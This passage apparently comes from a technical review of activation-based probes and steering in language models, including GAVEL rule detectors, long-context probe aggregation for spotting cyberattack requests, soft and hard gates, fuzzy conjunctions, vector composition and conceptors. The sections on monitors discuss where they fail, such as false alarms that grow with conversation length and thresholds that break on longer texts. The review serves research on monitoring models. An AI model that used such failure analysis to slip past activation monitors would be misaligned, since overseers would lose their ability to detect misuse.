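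Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with a detector that reads the plain text, which the work on ActivationReasoning did not do. Given the meaning of each category but not the rules, GPT-4 found 92% of the forbidden conversations on average, with almost no false alarms, while GAVEL found 94%. When GPT-4 also received the rules, its false positive rate for election propaganda rose from 0 to 30%. This makes sense because the rule, "create content and electoral politics", also covers neutral articles about elections. GAVEL's low error rate in this category suggests that its detectors respond to something narrower than their names imply.

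Results were worse on ordinary chats. At least one rule wrongly applied to 0.8% of conversations from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, and to 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an assistant. The classifier trained directly on the categories wrongly flagged 3% of UltraChat conversations. The rules may do worse on UltraChat because four of the nine contain "create content", and people often ask an assistant to write something. If one chat in 1,000 were a real violation, a false positive rate of 8.8% would make about 99 of every 100 alarms false.

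GAVEL's false positive rates also vary between experiments. In the main test, the rates for racism and online shopping scams both rounded to 0. In a comparison of two sources of activations, they were 9% and 14% with GAVEL's usual source. The near-zero rates therefore apply only to one trained detector with one set of thresholds, and an operator who changes either has to measure them again.

### Present anywhere in the conversation

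GAVEL counts an element as present if any token in a window reaches the threshold, and in most of the experiments the window was the whole conversation. Like Goldberg and colleagues' method, this is a disjunction over tokens, so false alarms add up. If a detector wrongly responds to 0.1% of tokens, independently of one another, it has a 63% chance of at least one false response in 1,000 tokens. Two such independent detectors would make "threaten and taxation" true in 40% of conversations of that length that contain neither. To keep an element's false positive rate at 1%, its detector could respond wrongly to only about one token in 100,000.

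Errors at neighbouring tokens are not independent, and GAVEL's measured rates are far below 63%. But the rate still grows as a conversation gets longer, so thresholds set on conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges may fail on one with 200.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The probes differ in how they combine scores from different tokens, though some also differ in other ways. The table gives their error rates in per cent.

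| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 detectors | 1.1 | 82.1 | 0.0 |
| Highest weighted mean over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

A mean over the whole text dilutes a short harmful passage until it disappears, while a maximum lets one bad token decide. The last row is a compromise. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines its unweighted form as the largest value of

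(1/T) · (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊T₋₁),

where sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the number of tokens in the window. With T = 10, a single token wrongly scored 1 among zeros raises the result only to 0.1. Training on very long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

Taking a maximum also requires a detector that works on every token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, for directions fitted to the last token of a text, scoring every token and keeping the maximum was worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons. The difference was up to 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

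Counting concepts over a whole conversation also changes what "and" means. A user might ask about tax deductions and, an hour later, want lines for a threatening villain in a play. "Threaten" and "taxation" are each true somewhere in the conversation, so the tax scam rule applies, although nobody made a threat about taxes. Requiring both at the same token would be too strict. Every rule needs at least two elements, and only 54% of the forbidden conversations that GAVEL detected had any token with several active elements, so this requirement would lose at least 46% of them. GAVEL allows a window of a few hundred tokens as a middle option, but the right length depends on the rule. "Or" is unaffected, because "B or C at some token" is true in exactly the same conversations as "B at some token, or C at some token".

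Over a whole conversation, a negation such as "not taxation" means that taxation has not come up so far, so it can be true at one token and false at a later one. GAVEL's nine rules contain no negations, so with a window that covers the whole conversation, a condition stays true once it becomes true, even if a single mistaken reading caused it.

### Hard and soft gates

CAST and GAVEL's Boolean rules are hard gates, which apply an intervention in full or not at all. A soft gate scales the intervention by a value between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace each token's internal state h with

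(1 − g) · h + g · T(h),

where T(h) is the fully steered state and g is the output of a probe for the unwanted behaviour. If T adds a vector αv, the result is h + gαv, so g simply scales the vector.

Each probe was trained on only 32 examples of the unwanted behaviour and 32 harmless ones. If the probe at some layer cannot separate the two, its output stays near 0.5 and the gate applies about half the intervention to every text. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean either that a text is mildly toxic or that the probe cannot detect toxicity, and the gate treats both cases the same.

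In their tests, the soft gate beat CAST when both methods were allowed the same small loss in general ability. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, toxicity fell from 25.5% to 11.5% with CAST and to 8.6% with a soft gate on a standard steering vector. But the two methods differed in more than the gate. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) wrote both as h + α · g(h) · v and compared them under a similar limit. In Gemma 3 4B, toxicity was 3.7% with the hard gate and 3.5% with the soft one. In Qwen 3 1.7B, it was 3.6% with the hard gate and 4.1% with the soft one. I see no clear advantage for either gate in these figures.

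Fereidouni and colleagues gained more by adding two yes-or-no gates for each entry of the internal state. One is open if the entry separates the two kinds of text. The other is open if the entry's current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour than under the desired one, assuming both are equally common. With these gates and the soft gate, toxicity in Gemma 3 4B fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. The update multiplies the three gates, which is a conjunction, but the choice of t-norm makes no difference because every t-norm returns the soft gate's value g when both yes-or-no gates are 1, and 0 when either is 0.

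The choice matters when several parts of the condition are graded. For example, the condition might be "bridge and San Francisco", with values 0.7 and 0.6, and the steering vector might have a full strength of 10. The table shows what happens with these values and what happens if an error lowers "San Francisco" to 0.45.

| Conjunction | Degree | Soft gate | Hard gate at 0.5 | Soft gate after the error | Hard gate after the error |
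|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 6.0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0.42 | 4.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.65 | 6.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 10 |

A hard gate on the minimum gives the same result as thresholding each concept at 0.5 and applying Boolean logic. For operators who want to adjust a rule's sensitivity, Rozenfeld and colleagues propose a graded score, the geometric mean √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.65. This score is not a t-norm, because it can exceed the lowest activation, and it cannot be the probability that both concepts are present, which is at most 0.6. For a single rule, it ranks conversations exactly as the product does, but unlike the product, it keeps scores comparable between short and long rules.

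Rozenfeld and colleagues say that the geometric mean drops sharply if any required element is missing. This holds for short rules, but the drop shrinks as rules get longer. With one element at 0.05 and the others at 0.95, the score is 0.22 for two elements, 0.36 for three and 0.71 for ten. GAVEL's rules join at most three parts with "and", so the smaller drop in long rules hardly affects them.

The Łukasiewicz gate is the weakest of the four in the table, but it isn't the weakest for every condition. Suppose the condition is "bridge and (San Francisco or California)", and "California" has the value 0.5. The disjunction is 0.6 under the maximum, 0.8 under the product version and 1 under Łukasiewicz. The soft gates then have strengths of 6, 5.6 and 7 respectively, so the Łukasiewicz gate is the strongest.

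A soft gate suits changes that come in degrees, such as making a text less toxic, better than it suits refusal. A model given 42% of a refusal vector may refuse, answer normally or write something confused, and the degree to which the condition holds does not determine which.

### What an operator can promise

With thresholded Boolean logic, an operator can promise a fixed verdict, which holds as long as no reading crosses its threshold. One can also calculate how large an error the verdict tolerates. Subtract each concept's threshold from its reading, then replace "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum. For "bridge and (San Francisco or California)" with thresholds of 0.5, this gives

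min(0.2, max(0.1, 0)) = 0.1.

The result is positive, so the condition is true, and it stays true as long as every reading is off by less than 0.1. Logging this margin with each verdict would let people review the close decisions first. The calculation covers rules with "and" and "or", and "not" reverses the sign of the difference.

With fuzzy logic and a soft gate, the operator can instead guarantee that a bounded error in the readings causes a bounded change in the intervention. If each reading is off by at most 0.05, the strength in the running example changes by at most 0.5 out of 10 under the minimum, 0.7 under the product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. Only the bound for the minimum stays the same for rules of any length. The guarantee doesn't hold for rules that use the all-or-nothing negation, because its output can jump from 0 to 1. It also covers only the vector that the gate adds, and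 a slightly different vector can still change the next word the model writes and therefore the rest of the answer.

Probabilities allow an operator to state an error rate. If 0.7 and 0.6 are calibrated, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of both concepts between 0.3 and 0.6. An operator who intervenes in all such cases will therefore be wrong in 40% to 70% of them. Whether to do so depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, intervening is worthwhile when the probability is above

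F / (F + M).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, this limit is 0.2, and the operator should intervene however the two concepts are related. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the limit is 0.67, and the operator should not intervene. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 0.5, and the decision depends on how often the concepts occur together.

An operator can also measure a rule's error rate directly, without calibrating any of its parts, as Rozenfeld and colleagues did. But even if a rule gives no false alarms in 500 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample, and GAVEL's results on UltraChat show how much the choice of sample matters.

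Doubtful cases can go to a slower, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. A prompt passes if its probe score is below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, a language model classifies the prompt. A combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although these estimates are highly uncertain.

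For a formula, this amounts to a logic with the values true, false and undecided. A conjunction is false if any part is false, true if all parts are true, and undecided otherwise. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.65, "bridge" is true and "San Francisco" is undecided, so their conjunction is undecided and the system would query the language model. If "San Francisco" fell below 0.4, the conjunction would be false and the system would not need to query the model.

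## Interventions meant to bring about a combination of concepts

A formula can also describe the goal of an intervention. Someone might want a model to write about a bridge and San Francisco, or to sound casual and not like an expert. Most methods build one operation for each concept and then combine the operations. Whether the output shows the combination depends on how the later layers process the changed state.

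### Why a sum is not a conjunction

The simplest method adds a steering vector for each concept to the internal state h:

h′ = h + αv + βw,

where v belongs to concept A, w belongs to concept B, and α and β are the strengths. Nothing in this sum makes it a conjunction. An operator who wanted "A or B" could add the same two vectors, and the sum stays the same if one of the concepts is already present and only the other is missing.

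Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c. Adding both at strength 1 raises the reading of each concept by 1 + c. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these cosines in the language model Llama 3.2 3B. At one layer, the cosine was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", so the two vectors partly cancel and each reading would rise by only 0.55. For "casual" and "empathetic", the cosine was 0.46, so each reading would rise by 1.46.

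The vectors can also differ in length. Ghasemi and colleagues found that, among the vectors for five personality traits, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors had this ratio and a cosine of −0.45, adding them would raise the first concept's reading by 2.8 − 0.45 = 2.35 but lower the second's by 0.45 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.26.

An operator can correct for both problems by scaling the vectors to length 1 and using the strength 1/(1 + c) for each, where c is the cosine between them. Both readings then rise by exactly 1. But the total change to the internal state has length √(2/(1 + c)), which is 1.4 for vectors at right angles, 1.9 for a cosine of −0.45, and grows without limit as the vectors approach opposite directions. Large changes tend to make a model's text repetitive or incoherent, so the more the concepts conflict, the more fluency the operator risks losing for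 the same rise in both readings.

### How often both concepts appear

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) counts how often two concepts appear in the same output. Its method, LinEAS, replaces each entry z of the internal state with ωz + b. Training chooses ω and b for many layers together so that activations on ordinary sentences have a distribution like that of activations on sentences about the concept. An optional penalty leaves most entries unchanged.

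To combine concepts A and B, the intervention applies one concept's map after the other's. Applying A's map first gives ω_Bω_A z + ω_B b_A + b_B. Applying B's map first changes the last two terms to ω_A b_B + b_A. The order therefore matters, although "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in all the candidate logics.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained maps for "day", "night", "elephant", "football" and "fishing". They had the small model Gemma 2 2B continue "Once upon a time" and used another model to identify the concepts in the continuations. Lin-AcT, an earlier method, fits each layer's map separately. The table gives average rates in per cent, and the LinEAS figures come from versions with slightly different penalties.

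| Method | One concept, using its own map | One of two concepts, combined | Both concepts, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-AcT | 82 | 17 | 1.3 |
| LinEAS | 73 | 52 | 19 |
| Prompting for both | – | 39 | 17 |

Lin-AcT did best with single concepts but almost always failed with pairs, so success with single concepts is a poor guide to success with combinations. LinEAS did slightly better than a prompt that asked for both concepts, but a model this small does not follow such prompts well.

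The rate for both concepts also can't be calculated from the middle column. Rodríguez and colleagues describe that column in one place as the rate for each concept and in another as the rate for at least one. If each concept appears in 52% of outputs, independent concepts would appear together in about 27%, so the observed 19% suggests that the maps interfere with each other. If 52% is the rate for at least one, independent concepts would appear together in only about 9%, and the maps would seem to reinforce each other.

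### Four ways to combine style vectors

In July 2026, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four ways to combine vectors for writing styles, such as using rhetorical questions or emojis. They first tuned the layer and strength of each vector separately. The methods are:

- Orthogonalized: remove from the second vector the part that points along the first, then add both.
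- Different layers: add each vector at its own best layer.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors at their tuned strengths.
- Unit norm: scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply the result by one common strength.

The first and third methods require both vectors to be at the same layer; otherwise, they reduce to the second. A language model scored each output from 0 to 100 for each style and for coherence. Subbiah and colleagues consider a coherence score below 75 too low. The table shows the average style score for pairs of styles, with the change relative to steering for one style alone in brackets.

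| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: style | Qwen2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: style | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 47 (−29) | 37 | 57 (−16) | 56 |
| Different layers | 50 (−27) | 41 | 53 (−19) | 48 |
| Tuned mean | 45 (−30) | 48 | 52 (−20) | 65 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 37 (−40) | 97 | 46 (−26) | 95 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56 (−20) | 76 | 49 (−23) | 88 |

Only the unit-norm method kept the text coherent, and every method weakened the styles. One style also tended to dominate. In Qwen, for example, the two styles scored 63 and 50 with the unit-norm method at layer 20.

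Orthogonalizing the second of two opposed vectors against the first stops it from lowering the first concept's reading, but the first vector still lowers the second concept's. If the original vectors have a cosine of −0.45, adding the first vector and the corrected second one raises the first concept's reading by 1 but the second's by only 0.35. Correcting the first vector instead would swap these two increases.

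With four styles, most methods no longer expressed them. The unit-norm outputs became more coherent as Subbiah and colleagues added styles, probably because the steering was weaker. Averaging n vectors gives each one only 1/n of the common strength, so going from two styles to four halves the strength applied to each. One could raise the common strength to compensate, but would then have to retune it for each number of styles.

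### Rotating towards whatever is missing

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to avoid the problems of sums by rotating part of the internal state. It needs no training beyond computing a direction for each attribute from contrasting examples. At each token it does the following:

1. It computes the reading s of each attribute and sets a gate g = max(0, −s), so a gate opens only if the state points away from the attribute.
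2. It adds up the attributes' directions, each multiplied by its gate, to get a target direction.
3. It takes the part of the state that lies in the space spanned by the attributes, turns it to point in the target direction, and keeps its length. The rest of the state stays the same.

An optional further step adds a small vector for each attribute whose gate is open.

The gates suit a conjunction better than a fixed sum does, because they respond to whichever part is missing. But the rotation can remove a part that is already present. Suppose the directions for A and B are at right angles, the readings are 0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, and the state has no other component in the attributes' space. Only B's gate is open, so the rotation turns the whole component towards B. B's reading becomes √(0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.63, and A's falls to 0. A's gate stays closed at the next layer unless A's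 reading has become negative.

On average, ORBIT still scored higher than adding vectors. For pairs of personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the mean score for the targeted traits was 1.8 out of 10 without steering, 2.5 with added vectors and 4.0 with ORBIT. For pairs of conversational tones, the scores were 5.1, 5.7 and 5.9.

A mean can rise even when one attribute gets worse, so Ghasemi and colleagues also report a "geometric gain", which is positive only if every targeted attribute improves. It was positive for ORBIT in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of attributes. But for three tones in Llama 3.2 3B it was only 0.02, and by a separate measure the tone that did worst lost about one point on average. For the opposed pair "concise" and "expert", the scores rose from 5.8 to 6.4 and from 7.5 to 7.7.

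Reversing the direction for B changes the goal from "A and B" to "A and not B". In a test of "casual and not expert", the score for "casual" rose from 1.5 to 8.2, the score for "expert" fell from 7.3 to 1.4, and coherence fell from 95 to 84. The effect is large, but casual answers seldom sound expert anyway. "Casual and not empathetic" would be a harder test because those two directions have a cosine of 0.46, so subtracting the "empathetic" direction would cancel almost half of the push towards "casual".

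### A separate layer for each attribute

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026), Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues returned to plain addition, suspecting that earlier failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they tested each attribute at four layers and five strengths, then added each vector at its own best layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was 6 for the output language and 14 for conciseness.

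With both vectors, the models could answer an English question briefly in German, for example. But the combined scores were generally lower than those from prompting for a short answer in that language. Language combined more reliably with a third attribute, related to refusal, and steering worked better than prompting for that pair. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well if they are nearly at right angles. The refusal-related vector met this condition throughout the network, while conciseness overlapped slightly with language at later layers. This hypothesis is plausible, but three attributes are too few to test it as a general rule.

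Subbiah and colleagues' poor results with different layers don't necessarily contradict this. They considered only layers 16 and 20, and if two styles had the same best layer, they moved one vector by a single layer. They also combined styles, which may overlap more than a language and a behaviour do.

Kang and colleagues' score does not measure how often both attributes appear together. They average each measure over all outputs and then take the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose half of the answers are in German but as long as before, and the other half are in English and extremely short. The language and conciseness measures would each be about 0.5, and so would their harmonic mean, although no answer is both German and short. The score would be the same if half of the answers were both German and short and the other half were neither. Subbiah and colleagues' separate averages for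 each style have the same limitation.

### Filters instead of vectors

Conceptors have explicit AND, OR and NOT operations. Jaeger developed them in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) for networks that process signals over time. Postmus and Abreu used them, including the AND operation, to steer language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024).

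A conceptor is a matrix C that acts as a soft filter on the internal state. To build one, a researcher collects internal states for a concept and computes their correlation matrix R, which records how strongly the states extend in each direction. The conceptor is then

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the number α, called the aperture, sets how much the filter lets through. In a principal direction of R where the states have an average squared size of σ, the filter multiplies the state by the gate value

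γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²).

With α = 1, an average squared size of 1.5 gives a gate value of 0.6, and an average of 7/3 gives 0.7. A gate value describes the filter, not how strongly the concept is present in a particular text.

Jaeger defines the three operations as follows:

- NOT C = I − C
- C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- C OR B = NOT (NOT C AND NOT B)

OR gives the conceptor for the sum of the two correlation matrices, which amounts to merging the data. NOT inverts the correlation matrix, so strong directions become weak and weak ones strong. If some gate values are exactly 0, the inverses in the formula for AND don't exist, so Jaeger defines the result as a limit.

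### The t-norm inside AND

If two conceptors have the same principal directions, the matrix formula applies to each direction separately. With gate values a and b, AND gives

1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1) = ab / (a + b − ab).

This function is a t-norm known as the Hamacher product. It is plainly commutative, and setting b = 1 gives a. Associativity is easier to see in the form

1/T − 1 = (1/a − 1) + (1/b − 1),

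where T is the result. The quantity 1/a − 1 is the ratio of what the filter blocks to what it passes. AND adds up these ratios, much as the Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up the shortfalls from 1.

For gate values of 0.7 and 0.6, AND gives 0.42/0.88, or about 0.48, which is between the product, 0.42, and the minimum, 0.6. OR gives about 0.79, which matches the result of merging the data, since (7/3 + 1.5)/(7/3 + 1.5 + 1) is also about 0.79.

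Like every t-norm except the minimum, the Hamacher product gives "A and A" a lower value than A. If A is 0.5, "A and A" is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and a conjunction of ten copies of A is 1/11. Mentioning a concept twice in a goal therefore narrows the filter, exactly as reducing the aperture would. "A and not A" is also 1/3 when A is 0.5, so a filter that should block everything lets through a third of the signal in that direction. Neither problem occurs if all gate values are 0 or 1.

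Jaeger proves that double negation and De Morgan's laws hold for all conceptors, but that distributivity does not. It fails even for gate values of 0 and 1 if the directions differ. For example, suppose the filters A, B and C each pass a different one of three lines through the same point in a plane. Then "B or C" passes the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is A. But neither "A and B" nor "A and C" passes anything, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" passes nothing.

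This example also shows that AND for conceptors differs from the conjunction of two facts. AND passes only directions that both filters pass. If "bridge" and "San Francisco" each had a single direction, at right angles to the other, AND would block both. A state containing both concepts would be the sum of the two directions, which OR would pass. AND therefore helps to produce texts about both concepts only if the model represents the combination in directions that the two sets of internal states share.

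Unlike an added vector, a filter also can't introduce a concept whose directions are missing from the internal state, because multiplying a component of 0 still gives 0.

### When AND and AND-NOT work

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues tested AND and AND-NOT on two pairs of topics in Gemma 2 2B (*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, May 2026). They built each conceptor from 100 pairs of opposed sentences and pooled both sides. The "sentiment" conceptor, for example, covers both positive and negative sentences and steers towards emotional content in general.

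They expected AND to need shared directions. To measure the overlap, they took the ten strongest directions for each topic and computed the average squared cosine between the two ten-dimensional spaces, which is 0 for spaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The overlap was about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment and about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. An appendix gives 0.28 and 0.53 for layer 15, so the contrast depends somewhat on where one measures it.

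Even an overlap of 0.19 is far above the roughly 0.004 expected for two random ten-dimensional spaces in the model's 2,304 dimensions. Part of the overlap probably has nothing to do with the topics, because the correlation matrices include the average internal state, which is similar for all English sentences. If the two topics share one of their ten directions, the overlap is at least 0.1.

The test had 300 multiple-choice questions per pair, such as what the government's top priority should be. Each question had one answer that touched on both topics, two that touched on only one, and one that touched on neither. The table shows the average probability that the model assigned to the target answer for the best configuration of each operation.

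| Goal | Overlap | Without steering | With the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| political AND sentiment | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| abortion AND LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| sentiment AND NOT political | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

AND-NOT worked for both pairs. It also raised the share of the model's final choices that were only about sentiment from 27% to 36%, and the share only about abortion from 19% to 30%. For the second pair, the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22, so the operation suppressed the unwanted topic.

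The evidence that AND needs overlap is weaker. AND raised the probability of the answer with both topics by 0.06 for the pair with little overlap and by 0.05 for the pair with more. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that, despite this increase, the model did not choose that answer more often for the pair with little overlap. Two pairs in one small model can't establish a rule. The experiment also did not test adding vectors, so it doesn't show whether conceptors combine topics better than a sum.

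They did compare the methods on single topics. They called a configuration degenerate if its outputs averaged more than twice the length of the unsteered ones, which usually meant the text was repetitive or incoherent.

| Method | Degenerate configurations |
|---|---|
| Adding the average internal state for the topic | 58% |
| Adding the difference from neutral text | 30% |
| Replacing the state with its filtered version | 38% |
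| Mixing the state with its filtered version | 13% |

Replacing the original state produced more degenerate configurations than the better of the two added vectors. Conceptors were therefore safer only when mixed with the original state, and this version steered less effectively. The percentages depend on which strengths the researchers tested.

### From operators to outputs

Jaeger's laws are exact statements about matrices. If two formulas give the same conceptor, steering a model with either one at the same layer and strength has the same effect. But the laws don't guarantee that steering with AND produces text with both concepts, because the later layers and the random choice of words also affect the text after the conceptor is applied. Adding a sum of vectors that raises both readings by exactly 1 doesn't guarantee this either, for the same reason.

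To test an intervention meant to combine concepts A and B, one would sort the outputs into four groups: both concepts, only A, only B, and neither. An intervention for "A and B" should produce more outputs with both concepts than the unsteered model, steering for A or B alone, or a prompt that asks for both. An intervention for "A and not B" should produce more outputs with only A. The judge should read the text rather than the steered internal state, because adding a concept's vector raises that concept's measured activation whether or not the text changes. The judge should also check that each output is coherent, since a method could otherwise pass by writing a string of related words. If the goal is a bridge *in* San Francisco, the judge also has to check that the text places the bridge there.

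With such a judge, an operator can get a combination from an unreliable intervention by generating several outputs and keeping one that passes. If 19% of outputs contain both concepts, as with LinEAS, there is about a 98.5% chance that at least one of 20 independent outputs will contain both. The operator can then guarantee the combination to the extent that the judge is reliable, whichever algebra produced the intervention.
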